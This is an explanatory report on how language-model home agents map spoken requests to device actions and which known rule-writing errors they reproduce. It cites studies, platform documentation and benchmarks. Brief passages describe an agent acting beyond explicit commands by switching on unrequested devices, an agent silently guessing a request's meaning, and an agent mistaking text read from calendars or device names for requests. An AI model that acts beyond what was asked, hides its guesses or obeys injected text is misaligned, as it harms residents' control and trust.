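# Checking language-model control of smart homes against known automation errors

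## How a spoken request becomes a device action

In a smart home, software can operate the lights, locks, heating and other appliances over a network. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 21 connected devices per household in the United States in 2025. Many residents automate their devices by writing if-then rules in an app, and since 2015 researchers have catalogued the mistakes people make in these rules. Large language models now do part of this work. These programs can interpret a resident's request in ordinary words, work out which devices to operate and when, and call other software to do it. The practical question is which known mistakes recur when a model chooses the action, and which checks built for rules still catch them.

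### The parts of a rule

A trigger-action rule is an instruction of the form "if this happens, while these conditions hold, do that". Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) define its three parts in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*. The trigger describes an event, which is a change in the status of a device or sensor. The condition, which is optional, is a statement about the state of the home that is either true or false at any given moment. The action is a change that the system makes to a device. For example, under the rule "if the front door opens, while it is dark outside, turn on the hall light", when the door opens, the platform checks whether it is dark and, if so, sends a command to the light.

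Commercial platforms use the same structure under slightly different names. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* calls a trigger a "starter". A rule may have several starters, and any one of them can start it. The person writing the rule chooses whether all of its conditions must hold or only one.

An event happens at an instant, while a state lasts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "the temperature falls below 75 °F", which is a trigger because it refers to the moment of the drop, and "the temperature is below 75 °F", which is a condition that holds for as long as the room stays that cool. The wordings are similar enough that people confuse them when they write rules. Suppose a room cools past 75 °F at noon and stays below it until evening. A rule triggered by the drop fires once, at noon. If a resident installs the same rule at one o'clock, it does not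 fire that day, because the drop has already happened.

The platform checks a rule's conditions only when its trigger occurs. If the front door opens at 17:00 in daylight and stays open until after dusk, the hall light does not turn on, because nightfall is not the trigger.

An action changes a device's status, and that change is an event that can trigger another rule. For example, a rule that turns on the hall light sets off a second rule whose trigger is "the hall light turns on."

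### How a home agent works

Before language models, voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Google Assistant matched what a resident said against predefined templates. According to Yu and colleagues, that method works well for "Turn on the living room lights at 6 p.m." but badly for "Make the living room bright after sunset", where the system has to work out what the speaker means. Home Assistant, an open-source automation platform that people run on a computer at home, gives a still vaguer example in *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). A resident says only "It's dark", and the model may ask whether to turn on some lights.

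A home agent is a language model that reads device states and operates devices through software calls. The model produces only text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into calls. In its developer documentation Home Assistant sets out the cycle:

1. The platform sends the model the resident's request, some instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a software function with a name, a description of what it does and a list of the values it accepts.
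2. The model replies with an answer for the resident, or with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it.
3. The platform checks that the values have the right form, runs the function and returns the result. If the function fails, the result contains an error message, and the model can try something else.
4. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools. Home Assistant's example code allows ten rounds at most.

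The model uses tools to read the home as well as to change it, and one of them returns the current states of the devices as text. Residents decide which devices the model can reach. They can also add tools by exposing scripts, which are stored sequences of device actions. The platform converts each exposed script into a tool that the model can call. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* advises residents to describe each script carefully, since the description is the model's only information about when to use it.

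Each tool can also have labels that record, for instance, whether it only reads and whether it can change or remove something that already exists. Home Assistant assumes that a tool without labels writes, is destructive and reaches outside the system. The labels help the model decide when to call a tool, but they do not themselves block anything.

This cycle gives the agent limited information about the effects of its actions. The check in step 3 covers only the form of a call, so it accepts any permitted thermostat temperature whether the house is occupied or empty. The result describes the call but leaves out its later effects. If a call starts a heater, the result shows that the heater is on, but the model gets the room's temperature an hour later only if something prompts it to read the sensor again.

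Yu and colleagues built a research agent, IoTGPT, that follows a more fixed route on Samsung's SmartThings platform. The model first classifies the request as a rule, a direct command or a question about the home. IoTGPT then fetches the list of connected devices and their functions, which makes the model less likely to include devices the home does not have, such as window blinds, in its plan. Next, the model splits the request into subtasks. For "make the bedroom ready for sleep", these might include adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the sleep light. A second stage translates each subtask into device commands with blanks for the values. A third fills in the blanks from the resident's known preferences, or with cautious defaults where no preference is known. The resident can edit the plan before IoTGPT passes it to SmartThings.

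This reasoning delays the device action. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, one existing agent took up to 151 seconds to process a simple instruction, long enough for someone to come home or open a window after the model had read the states.

### One-off commands, scheduled workflows and standing rules

Some requests are only questions, such as how many lights are on. A request to change something in the home can produce one of three outputs.

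A one-off command is a device action that the agent carries out at once. It can cover several devices. For example, Alexander (2026), in *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home*, suggests using a single sentence on the way out to turn off all the lights, close the garage door and start the robot vacuum. Once the calls have returned, the only trace of the request in the system is the new states of the devices.

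A scheduled workflow is a list of device actions that the agent registers to run once at a later time. *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (Alexander, 2025) includes about the smallest possible example, "Turn off the lights in 10 minutes".

A standing rule is a trigger-action rule that stays active until someone removes it. Once the platform has installed a rule, the rule is the same kind of object whether a resident built it by hand or a model wrote it from a sentence.

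The outputs differ mainly in how old their information is when they run. A one-off command usually runs seconds or minutes after the model reads the home's state. A workflow may run hours or days after the model planned it, in a home that has since changed. A standing rule can fire months later, in circumstances the user didn't mention when asking for it.

Google also offers one-time automations. A request such as "Turn on the lights next time I get home" creates a rule that waits for an event, as a standing rule does, but Google deletes it as soon as it starts running. Until then, it can affect the home's other rules.

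### What Google Home and Home Assistant offer in late 2026

Google's assistant, Gemini for Home, can produce all three outputs. One-off commands come at no extra cost, and *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that residents have been able to combine media and device commands in one request since September 2026. Residents can also delay a spoken command by up to seven days, according to Google's *Scheduling smart home Actions*. They have to give an exact time, because "tomorrow" alone produces an error.

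Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, which covers the search bar of the Google Home app, states that simple device control is free but creating automations, or standing rules, in natural language requires a paid subscription. The app also has a "Help me create" feature that generates starters, conditions and actions from a resident's typed or spoken description. The resident can edit these and must save the automation before it exists. Google restricts the feature to adult administrators of the home and cautions that the resulting automations may affect everyone who lives there.

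Home Assistant groups its tools by how much access they give a model. The "Device control" set gives a model the same abilities as the platform's built-in voice assistant. The model can see and operate only the devices the owner has exposed, and it cannot perform administrative tasks. A wider set lets a model read every device, log and history and perform any action. Home Assistant limits this set to administrators and does not offer it to voice assistant devices, so a smart speaker gets device control at most.

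Both platforms also let AI agents from other companies connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent use another program's tools. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* covers Claude and ChatGPT, among others. In a new installation, the main connection offers every set of tools but only to administrator accounts, and the owner can restrict it to read-only tools. The platform's October 2026 release made the connection more prominent. *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026) lists "Connect your AI in one click" among the changes.

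Google opened its own version, Home MCP, to early access on 16 September 2026 for American subscribers to its $20-a-month tier. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a connected agent can access every device and its event history but cannot unlock doors. Google warns developers that connecting an agent may lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that by mid-November the early-access tools also let outside agents create and update automations, which remain in the home as standing rules.

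### Kinds of check

Several kinds of check can take place between a request and its consequences. Many need a safety property, a statement about the home that must always be true, such as "no window is open while nobody is home".

A static check analyzes rules or planned actions before anything runs. "Help me create" includes a limited one that flags a generated rule if it refers to a missing device or an unsupported value, and the resident cannot activate the rule until the errors are fixed. For contradictions between rules, Google's help page instead advises residents to avoid pairs such as one automation that turns the lights off at 6 p.m. and another that turns them on at the same time.

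Model checking is a more thorough static check. A program builds a simplified model of the home, in which each state is one combination of facts (window open, door locked, nobody home). It then explores the states that the rules and outside events can lead to, looking for one that breaks a safety property.

Simulation means running planned actions in a software copy of the home to see what happens. Zhang and colleagues used a three-dimensional simulated house with 162 devices, where study participants could watch faulty rules misfire without needing a real smart home.

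A runtime guard is software that sits between the devices and the agent or rules controlling them, and it can block an action just before it runs. It can read the home's state at that moment, which a check made hours earlier can only predict. The crudest guard would be a flat ban on one action, and Google's refusal to let outside agents unlock doors has that effect.

The last two checks involve the resident. In a clarification, the agent asks what the resident wants because the request is unclear. Keverenge reports that Gemini can now ask which device a resident meant when several match the request. In a confirmation, the agent asks the resident to approve an action it has already chosen. When an owner connects Claude to Home Assistant, Claude asks for permission before it calls any tools. The reply to "It's dark" is somewhere between the two, since the resident's intent is unclear but the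 model already has an action to propose.

### An example household

The following example household is fictional. It has a heater and a motorised window in the bedroom, a smart lock on the front door, and three standing rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bedroom temperature rises above 25 °C | None | Open the bedroom window |
| 2 | The clock reaches 23:00 | None | Lock the front door |
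| 3 | A resident arrives | None | Unlock the front door |

Google's list of automation actions includes locking a smart lock but not unlocking one, so the household uses a platform that allows both.

At 16:30 on a winter afternoon, nobody is home and the bedroom is at 19 °C. A resident who will arrive at 18:00 asks the home agent by phone to have the bedroom at 26 °C by then. The heater adds 1 °C every ten minutes, so warming the room by seven degrees takes 70 minutes if nothing else affects the temperature. The heater must therefore start by 16:50.

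The agent could meet the request with any of the three outputs. With a one-off command, it turns the heater on at 16:30, and the bedroom should reach 26 °C at 17:40. With a scheduled workflow, it sets the heater to start at 16:50 that day. It could also interpret the request as a habit and write a standing rule that starts the heater at 16:50 every afternoon, although the resident spoke only of today. Rules 1, 2 and 3 remain active in each case.

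## The errors people make when they write rules

The example household's rules contain an error before anyone asks an agent for anything. Rule 2 locks the front door at 23:00, and Rule 3 unlocks it when a resident arrives. If a resident comes home at 23:40, Rule 3 unlocks the door, and no rule locks it again until 23:00 the next day. Both rules work as written, but the person who wrote them probably expected the door to be locked overnight.

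Two 2019 studies classify the errors people make when they write automation rules. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues identified ten classes and tested whether people could predict what faulty rules would do. In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner collected nine classes from earlier research and checked whether commercial platforms prevented those errors.

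### Events, states and kinds of action

Both studies draw on *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015). Earlier proposals for richer rule languages had neglected the difference between events and states, which Huang and Cakmak examined in two user studies. Participants interpreted the behaviour of rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a given behaviour.

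Huang and Cakmak also distinguished three kinds of action. An instantaneous action, such as sending a message, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing coffee, takes a while and then ends by itself. A sustained action, such as turning on a light, has an effect that lasts until something reverses it.

The confusion does the most harm when a rule joins two triggers with "and". Palekar and colleagues repeat an example from Huang and Cakmak, in which someone who wants an email whenever they get to work on time writes "If I arrive at work and it is 9am, then send myself an email". Both triggers are events, so the email is sent only if the person arrives exactly at 9am, and not if they arrive at 8:50.

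Joining two states causes a different problem, because the rule doesn't specify when to act. "If the door is open and the light is on" may stay true for hours. A platform could act once, when both parts become true, or keep acting while they stay true. Huang and Cakmak's participants had no clear idea which to expect.

### Ten classes of bug

*Visual Trace Debugging of Smart Home Rules* (Shaw, 2024) describes the ten classes of error that Brackenbury and colleagues identified, which fall into three groups. In the table below, the heating and coffee examples are Shaw's and the others are illustrations.

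| Group | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Infinite loop | One rule turns a lamp off whenever it turns on, and another turns it on whenever it turns off |
| Control flow | Contradictory action | The home alternates between heating and air conditioning and never settles |
| Control flow | Repeated triggering | A resident expects one alert when the bedroom passes 25 °C, but the temperature hovers there and every crossing sends another |
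| Timing | Nondeterministic timing | A resident arrives at exactly 23:00, and the door ends up locked or unlocked depending on which rule runs first |
| Timing | Extended action | A coffee rule fires again while the machine is still brewing, and makes too much coffee |
| User expectations | Missing reversal | A rule turns the heater on at 17:00, and no rule turns it off |
| User expectations | Secure-default bias | A resident assumes that the front door locks itself again after Rule 3 unlocks it |
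| User expectations | Time-window fallacy | A rule closes the windows if rain starts while nobody is home, and a resident expects it to work when the rain began before everyone left |
| User expectations | Priority conflict | A resident expects Rule 2 to overrule Rule 3 at night |
| User expectations | Flipped triggers | A resident wants a light when the door opens after dark, but writes "if it gets dark while the door is open" |

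The classes overlap. The late arrival at 23:40 involves a missing reversal, because no rule relocks the door, but it may also involve secure-default bias or a priority conflict, depending on what the resident believed. The control-flow and timing classes mostly describe what the system does, while the user-expectation classes describe how that differs from what someone expects. The same two rules could therefore be a bug in one home and correct in another where the residents lock the door by hand when they come in.

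Brackenbury and colleagues then ran an online study with 153 participants. They assigned each participant to one temporal paradigm, meaning one way of expressing time in rules, and showed them ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug from one of the ten classes. Participants predicted how each rule would behave, and for most of the classes, a bug made it harder to predict correctly.

This is evidence that people often miss a bug when they read through a rule. It does not show how often each bug occurs in real homes, because the researchers wrote the rules and chose how many were faulty. Some classes of bug are probably harder to spot than others. In Shaw's own experiment, 16 people debugged rules with four kinds of fault, and the results differed significantly between kinds.

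### Nine classes of error on eight platforms

Palekar and colleagues define an error as a case where the platform does something other than what the user intended. They left out faults in the platforms themselves. They examined Amazon Alexa, Google Home, IFTTT, Zapier, Microsoft Flow, automate.io, SmartRules and Stringify, in the versions available on 21 January 2019.

Two researchers independently tried a set of example rules on each platform and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated an error "possible" if the interface did nothing to stop it, "prevented" if the interface blocked it, and "not applicable" if the platform lacked the feature needed to make it. The examples below are from the study, and the last three columns count platforms.

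| Error | Example | Possible | Not applicable | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of action reversal | A rule turns the lights on at 6pm, and no rule turns them off | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature interaction | One rule locks the doors at night, and another unlocks a door when someone comes home | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature chaining | A rule sends an email to the user's own account, which sets off a rule for new email | 6 | 2 | 0 |
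| Event+event | "If I arrive at work and it is 9am" | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| State+state | "If the door is open and the light is on" | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Missing trigger | The porch light goes off at 11pm while a resident is still out | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors at 9pm but not the basement door | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Secrecy violation | A rule posts private messages publicly on Facebook | 8 | 0 | 0 |
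| Integrity violation | Any new Instagram photo from the neighbourhood turns on a light | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Only SmartRules and Stringify prevented any errors, and both prevented the same two. Stringify displayed an error message when a user tried to save a rule that joined two events or two states. SmartRules made such rules impossible to build by offering only two forms: a rule that runs when any one of the listed events happens, and a rule that applies for as long as every listed state holds.

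A "not applicable" rating can reflect a missing feature that users needed. IFTTT accepted only one trigger per rule, so a user could not forget a second one. But a resident who wanted the porch light to go off only when everyone was home could not write that rule, and would still have come back to a dark porch. Palekar and colleagues point out that missing features also make a platform less useful, and they do not recommend limiting features to reduce errors.

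### What a program can detect and prevent

Palekar and colleagues next asked what a platform could do about each error as a user writes the rule. Their answer has three parts, divided by how much a program needs to know about what the user wants.

A program can detect event+event and state+state errors from the form of the rule, using only a list of which triggers are events and which are states. It can then reject these combinations without asking the user anything, because they are a poor way to express almost any intention.

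**Detectable, but dependent on intent.** This part contains lack of action reversal, feature interaction, feature chaining, secrecy violations and integrity violations. A program can detect these patterns but can't tell whether they are mistakes. For example, information-flow analysis can trace a photo from a private album to Facebook, but sharing the photo may be the rule's purpose. Similarly, if the example household adds a rule that heats the bedroom to 26 °C at 17:00, a program could work out that the heater will trigger Rule 1, which opens the window. Whether the open window usefully limits the heat or wastes it depends on what the residents want.

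Missing-trigger and missing-action errors are neither detectable nor preventable, because the fault is something the user left out. Nothing in the rule "lock the front and back doors" shows that the user also meant the basement door. The rule is complete and consistent, and it would be correct in a house where someone wants the basement door unlocked.

Some evidence supports Palekar and colleagues' placement of the middle part. Shaw notes that static analysis can find possible cases of repeated triggering but cannot always determine whether the repetition is intentional. Shaw reports that De Russis and Monge Roffarello found in 2018 that users sometimes kept redundant rules after a tool pointed them out. A tool that deleted every rule it flagged would have removed some that people wanted.

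The boundaries between the three headings are less firm than they appear. Detecting implicit chaining, in which one action sets off another rule through the physical world, requires information from outside the rules, because no digital link connects a thermostat to a temperature trigger. Palekar and colleagues suggest a list that pairs each action with a trigger it can eventually cause, and they expect that building one will require a model of the physical effects. Many homes also have rules on several platforms, and no single platform has access to all of them.

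Some missing triggers, however, can be detected. In *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, Nandi and Ernst built TrigGen, a tool that analyzes a rule's actions to determine which triggers the rule needs. They tested it on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source platform. Suppose the action part of a rule checks both the temperature and the wind before it extends an awning, but only a change in temperature triggers the rule. The missing wind trigger is detectable because the action part refers to the wind. The porch-light rule doesn't refer to who is home, so this method can't detect that omission.

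For errors that depend on intent, Palekar and colleagues propose several ways to get at what the user wants, though they did not build or test them:

- A platform could compare a new rule with a large collection of other people's rules. If most users who turn lights on at a set time also turn them off, it could suggest the missing half.
- It could warn the user about a possible error and explain the reason. Too many warnings would teach people to ignore them.
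- It could let the user try the rule in a virtual home before installing it.
- It could ask test questions, such as "If it is 9pm, should the door be locked or unlocked?", and compare the answers with what the rules would do. The difficulty is choosing a few questions that are likely to expose a mistake.

Comparison with other people's rules is the only one of these that could find a forgotten basement door without the user's help, but the result is still a guess based on what other households do.

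### An interface that separates events from states

Event+event and state+state errors are the ones a platform should be able to eliminate by design. In *SENSATION*, Desolda, Greco and colleagues (2021) tested how far such a design helps people write correct rules. Their tool, also called SENSATION, gives every rule the form "DO action WHEN event WHILE states". The user must pick exactly one event and may add any number of states. For each part, the tool lists only the items that fit, so the user cannot choose "the door is open" as an event.

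The researchers recruited 40 student volunteers in Italy and analysed the results of 38, excluding two who had technical problems. Each participant wrote rules for four scenarios with SENSATION and with EFESTO-5W, an existing tool that supports events and states but does not separate them. A correct rule scored 2, a partly correct one 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Scenario | SENSATION | EFESTO-5W | Significant difference? |
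|---|---|---|---|
| Record whoever rings the doorbell | 1.74 | 1.74 | No |
| Keep rain out of the windows while away from home | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes |
| With the alarm on, have no open windows | 1.20 | 1.18 | No |
| Open the front door when the camera detects the resident approaching | 1.05 | 0.66 | Yes |

Desolda and colleagues expected no difference on the doorbell task because it was a baseline that needs one event and no states. The rain and front-door tasks each need an event combined with a state, and the separate slots helped on both. But the scores stayed low. On the rain task, participants using SENSATION averaged 0.70 out of 2 and made 22 errors, against 36 with the other tool. The interface could ensure that a rule had an event and a state in the right places, but the participant still had to choose the right ones.

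In the alarm task, 23 participants were fully correct with SENSATION and 15 failed. With EFESTO-5W, only 9 were fully correct and 2 failed, while 27 were partly correct, mostly because they included the alarm as an event or as a state but not both. SENSATION's stricter form turned partial answers into clear successes and failures, which cancelled out in the average scores.

Many participants also found the alarm task ambiguous, which its wording helps to explain. "With the alarm on, there must be no open windows" is a safety property that someone can violate either by turning the alarm on while a window is open or by opening a window while the alarm is on. A rule with a single event covers only one of these cases.

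The participants had a mean age of about 22, described themselves as knowledgeable about technology and had very little training on either tool. The experiment does not show whether people with less experience would benefit more from the structure or struggle more with the choice it leaves them.

### Where the two lists agree

The next table lines up the two 2019 lists. The matches are approximate, because the two groups of researchers divided the errors differently.

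| What goes wrong | Brackenbury and colleagues | Palekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing undoes an action | Missing reversal | Lack of action reversal |
| Rules give conflicting commands | Contradictory action, priority conflict, nondeterministic timing | Feature interaction |
| One rule's action sets off another rule | Infinite loop | Feature chaining |
| The rule confuses events with states | Flipped triggers | Event+event, state+state |
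| A rule fires more often than expected | Repeated triggering | – |
| A rule fires while its last action is still running | Extended action | – |
| The user misjudges the period a rule covers | Time-window fallacy | – |
| The user assumes a safe default | Secure-default bias | – |
| The user leaves out a trigger or an action | – | Missing trigger, missing action |
| Private information leaks out | – | Secrecy violation |
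| An untrusted source controls a device | – | Integrity violation |

The lists agree on reversals, conflicts, chains and the confusion of events with states, but they differ in how broadly they define these errors. Brackenbury and colleagues have a class for chains that loop, while feature chaining also includes a chain that runs once and stops, as when a heater triggers Rule 1.

The list from Brackenbury and colleagues covers timing and mistaken beliefs better than the one from Palekar and colleagues, but it has no class for security or for incomplete rules. Palekar and colleagues cover both of those but say little about how long actions last or how often rules fire, so someone checking a set of rules would need both lists.

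Even the combined list has gaps. Shaw reproduces a later list in which Coppers and colleagues merged 59 types of conflict from several studies into 19 unintended behaviours. These include a condition that can never be true and a device that is unavailable when the rule needs it, neither of which has a class in the 2019 lists. The 2019 lists also have no class for a rule with the right structure but a wrong value, such as a misspelled state.

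### Errors among technical users

Wrong values are common in rules that people write as text. In *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, Anik, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied questions on the Home Assistant forum, where users share automations written in YAML, a structured text format. They collected 438 discussions from March to August 2022 and kept the 190 that included a YAML file and an accepted answer with a concrete solution. Of these, 129 were about debugging an automation, 52 were about how to build one, and 9 were about improving a working one.

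In *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, a newer version of the study, Anik, Gao and colleagues give examples of the 19 kinds of debugging problem they found. Two kinds appear 34 times each in their classification. In one, the user specified the wrong value for the platform to match. For example, one automation waited for a switch to change from "Off" to "On", but Home Assistant calls these states "off" and "on" and is case-sensitive, so the automation never ran. In the other, the user read or calculated data incorrectly. Formatting mistakes, such as wrong indentation or quotation marks, appear 20 times.

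Some of the rarer problems are technical versions of errors from the 2019 lists, such as confusing events with states. Home Assistant has one instruction that waits for a condition to become true and another that waits only if the condition is not already true. A user who could program wanted a morning routine to pause until it was bright enough outside and then turn off the lights, but chose the first instruction. If it was already bright when the routine started, the routine kept waiting for a change that had already happened.

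Another user set a condition of "after sunset" and "before sunrise", intending it to hold overnight. Home Assistant applies both parts to the same calendar day. No moment is both before that day's sunrise and after its sunset, so the condition could never be true.

A third user wanted a notification when the washing machine finished. The rule had no condition and fired when the machine's power use stayed below 0.1 watts for more than two minutes. Whenever the sensor briefly stopped reporting and then recovered, the rule fired again, so the user received a notification every few minutes. The accepted solution added a condition requiring the previous reading to be a number. In the terms of the 2019 lists, a missing condition caused repeated triggering.

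Missing conditions appear only three times in the classification but aren't necessarily rare in homes. People go to a forum when an automation visibly fails, but a rule that lacks a condition can work for months until someone comes home late. The researchers' selection also favours problems that a user can fix by editing one posted file, which tends to exclude conflicts between rules.

Anik and colleagues ran six publicly available YAML checkers on the 129 faulty files. The checkers detected at most 14 of the problems and fixed none. A file that contains "On" where Home Assistant expects "on" is still valid YAML, so a checker that tests only the format will accept it. The usual solution on the forum was to look up the device's possible states in Home Assistant's developer tools and copy the right one.

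## Which of these errors a home agent can make

A home agent can look up a switch's possible states before it writes a rule, so it should be less likely than a forum user to write "On" where Home Assistant expects "on". Other errors, such as a missing reversal, do the same harm whoever writes the rule. A standing rule can go wrong in more ways than a one-off command, which has no trigger. The rule may also have several conditions, and it can misfire for months.

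### The errors against the three outputs

The table below combines the two 2019 lists and adds the wrong values common on the Home Assistant forum. An entry is marked "observed" if a test or a user's report shows an agent making the error in that kind of output, and "inferred" if it follows from how the output works.

| What goes wrong | One-off command | Scheduled workflow | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
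| Nothing undoes an action | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Commands conflict | Yes, with an existing rule (inferred) | Yes, with a rule or another workflow (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| An action sets off a rule | Yes, but it cannot loop by itself (inferred) | Yes, but it cannot loop by itself (inferred) | Yes, including loops (inferred) |
| The wording confuses events with states | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
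| An action happens too often | Only if something repeats the request (inferred) | Only if something repeats the request (observed) | Yes (inferred) |
| The plan misjudges how long an action takes | Yes (inferred) | Yes (observed) | Yes (inferred) |
| The resident misjudges the period covered | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| The resident assumes a safe default | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
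| A trigger or an action is missing | Action only (observed) | Action only (inferred) | Either (inferred) |
| Private information leaks out | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| An untrusted source controls a device | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| A value is wrong | Yes (observed) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

An agent's standing rule can contain any error in the table, because the platform runs it the same way as a rule built by hand. Tests show that models can write rules badly. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), for example, a small model did worse on automations than on any other kind of task. But a success rate does not show which errors the failed rules contained, so the table's last column is based on reasoning.

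Loops require standing rules. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) gives a continuously flashing lamp as one result of errors in hand-written rules. A one-off command runs once and ends, so it cannot cause continuous flashing by itself, but it can start a loop that existing rules already contain. For example, two rules that keep reversing each other's changes to a lamp do nothing until someone switches the lamp, and a spoken "turn on the lamp" is enough to start the loop.

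One-off commands can also start finite chains of events. In two cases from the example household, the agent operates only the heater, but Rule 1 opens the window with nobody home once the heater takes the bedroom past 25 °C. This happens at about 17:30 after the heater command at 16:30, and at about 17:50 when the workflow starts the heater at 16:50.

An agent can easily schedule a workflow without a reversal. If it schedules the heater to start at 16:50 and nothing else, the heater runs until someone turns it off. A resident who gives a command at home can usually see the result and correct it, but may be asleep or out when a workflow runs. Workflows also depend on how long devices take, and models in *SimuHome* (2025) struggled to make two devices finish at the same time.

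An agent can create the same workflow twice, even if each workflow runs only once. *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Gemini Live, the assistant's conversational mode, was picking up its own voice on some devices. One user said that Gemini heard its spoken confirmation of a timer and set the same timer again. Each timer was correct, and a list of rules would not show that the repetition came through the microphone. Google said in September 2026 that it had begun rolling out improvements, but did not give the cause.

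An agent can also cause the security errors in a new way. A rule reacts only to the triggers its author chose, but an agent may read text from many places, such as calendar entries or device names, and could mistake any of it for a request.

### "Turn the heater off when I'm out"

In this request, "when I'm out" could describe an event (the resident leaves) or a state (the resident is away). *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a study of how people interpret triggers, similarly points out that if-then wording can leave it unclear exactly when a trigger will occur. In a rule editor, the resident has to choose between the event and the state, and people often choose wrongly. An agent chooses for the resident, who may never see the choice.

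Each reading gives a different result in the example household, where a workflow is due to start the heater at 16:50 in an empty house.

| Reading | What the agent does | Effect on the 16:50 heating |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Turns the heater off now | None |
| Event | Writes a rule: when the last resident leaves, turn the heater off | None, because everyone left hours earlier |
| State | Writes the same rule and a second one: when the heater turns on, while nobody is home, turn it off | The heater goes off again at once, and the resident comes home to a cold bedroom |

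The state reading needs two rules because the heater can end up running in an empty house either when the last resident leaves while it is on or when something turns it on after everyone has gone.

None of the readings is always correct. Suppose the resident leaves home with the heater on and makes the request by phone at nine in the morning. A rule based on the event reading won't fire until the next departure, so the heater runs all day. An agent that reads the home's state can see that the heater is on and the house is empty. It should turn the heater off immediately and then write the rule. Doing both corrects an error that a hand-built rule would have left in place.

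A silent guess can create an error just as easily. If the agent picks the state reading and replies only "Done", the resident has no reason to expect a problem. Weeks later, the agent schedules the heater for 16:50 and truthfully reports doing so. The heater starts, but the second rule stops it because of a request the resident may have forgotten.

The word "I" is also ambiguous. The rules in the table trigger only when the house is empty. An agent that took "I" literally would write a rule that turns off the heater when the speaker leaves, even if someone else is still in the bedroom.

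### "Put the porch light on at six"

A resident says this at 17:30. They most likely mean 18:00 that evening, which calls for a scheduled workflow, but they could mean every evening. They don't say when the light should go off.

If a resident asks only for the light to come on at 18:00 and the agent does exactly that, the light may still be on at noon the next day. The agent can avoid this missing reversal by also scheduling the light to turn off at 23:00 and telling the resident, who can then ask for a later time if, for example, a guest is due at midnight.

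If the agent adds the same action without mentioning it, the guest arrives at a dark porch, much as the resident did in Palekar and colleagues' missing-trigger example. The device actions are the same whether or not the agent mentions the addition, but mentioning it gives the resident a chance to correct the guess.

An agent that wrote a rule to turn the light on at 18:00 every evening would be making a larger guess. Without another rule to turn it off, the light would stay on from the first evening, and the later triggers would have no visible effect. The resident might conclude that the light was faulty.

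A home agent's success can depend heavily on details that people leave out of their requests. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynthDCB, a test set in simulated homes, cars and phones, and reports how nine models handled the same tasks in eight styles of wording. On home tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 76% of the time when a fixed template stated every detail, but 42% of the time when the wording left details out.

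Much of that drop comes from lost information. In the researchers' example, "set the bedroom lamp's brightness to 20%" becomes "make the bedroom light a little dimmer", but the correct answer is still 20%, which nobody could work out from the second version without other clues. The result is useful anyway, because residents do talk this way, and an agent that acts on such a request has to choose a number.

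Looking for hidden meaning in every request causes other errors. An explicit request such as "turn off the hall light" needs no interpretation beyond finding the light. *AdaHome* (2026) compared assistants that use small models in a simulated home with 12 devices. One of them, Harmony, has to reason about the resident's intent even when the command is explicit. Its false positive rate was 37.8%, which the researchers attribute to Harmony over-interpreting requests and switching on devices unnecessarily. Another, Sasha, often missed relevant devices because an intermediate step had filtered them out.

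### Devices that do not exist

A resident who builds a rule in an app picks each device from a list, so it is hard to pick one the home does not have. This helps explain why neither of the 2019 lists has a class for commands to missing devices. A language model can make this error because it produces text and can name any device.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for this error directly in *HomeBench*. They built 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices of at least ten types. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 170,000 instructions from lists of possible and impossible operations. An invalid instruction involves a missing device or something a device cannot do, and the model should return an error marker. A mixed instruction combines valid and invalid operations, and the model has to carry out the valid ones and reject the rest.

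Each model's prompt listed the state and functions of every device. An instruction counted as a success only if every operation in the answer was correct. The table gives success rates as percentages, and "examples" are worked answers included in the prompt.

| Instruction | Number in test | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | o3-mini, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 6,187 | 46.7 | 74.3 | 83.8 |
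| Invalid, one device | 6,765 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Valid, several devices | 245 | 13.9 | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Invalid, several devices | 97 | 0.0 | 61.9 | 64.0 |
| Mixed | 4,072 | 2.1 | 23.4 | 38.5 |

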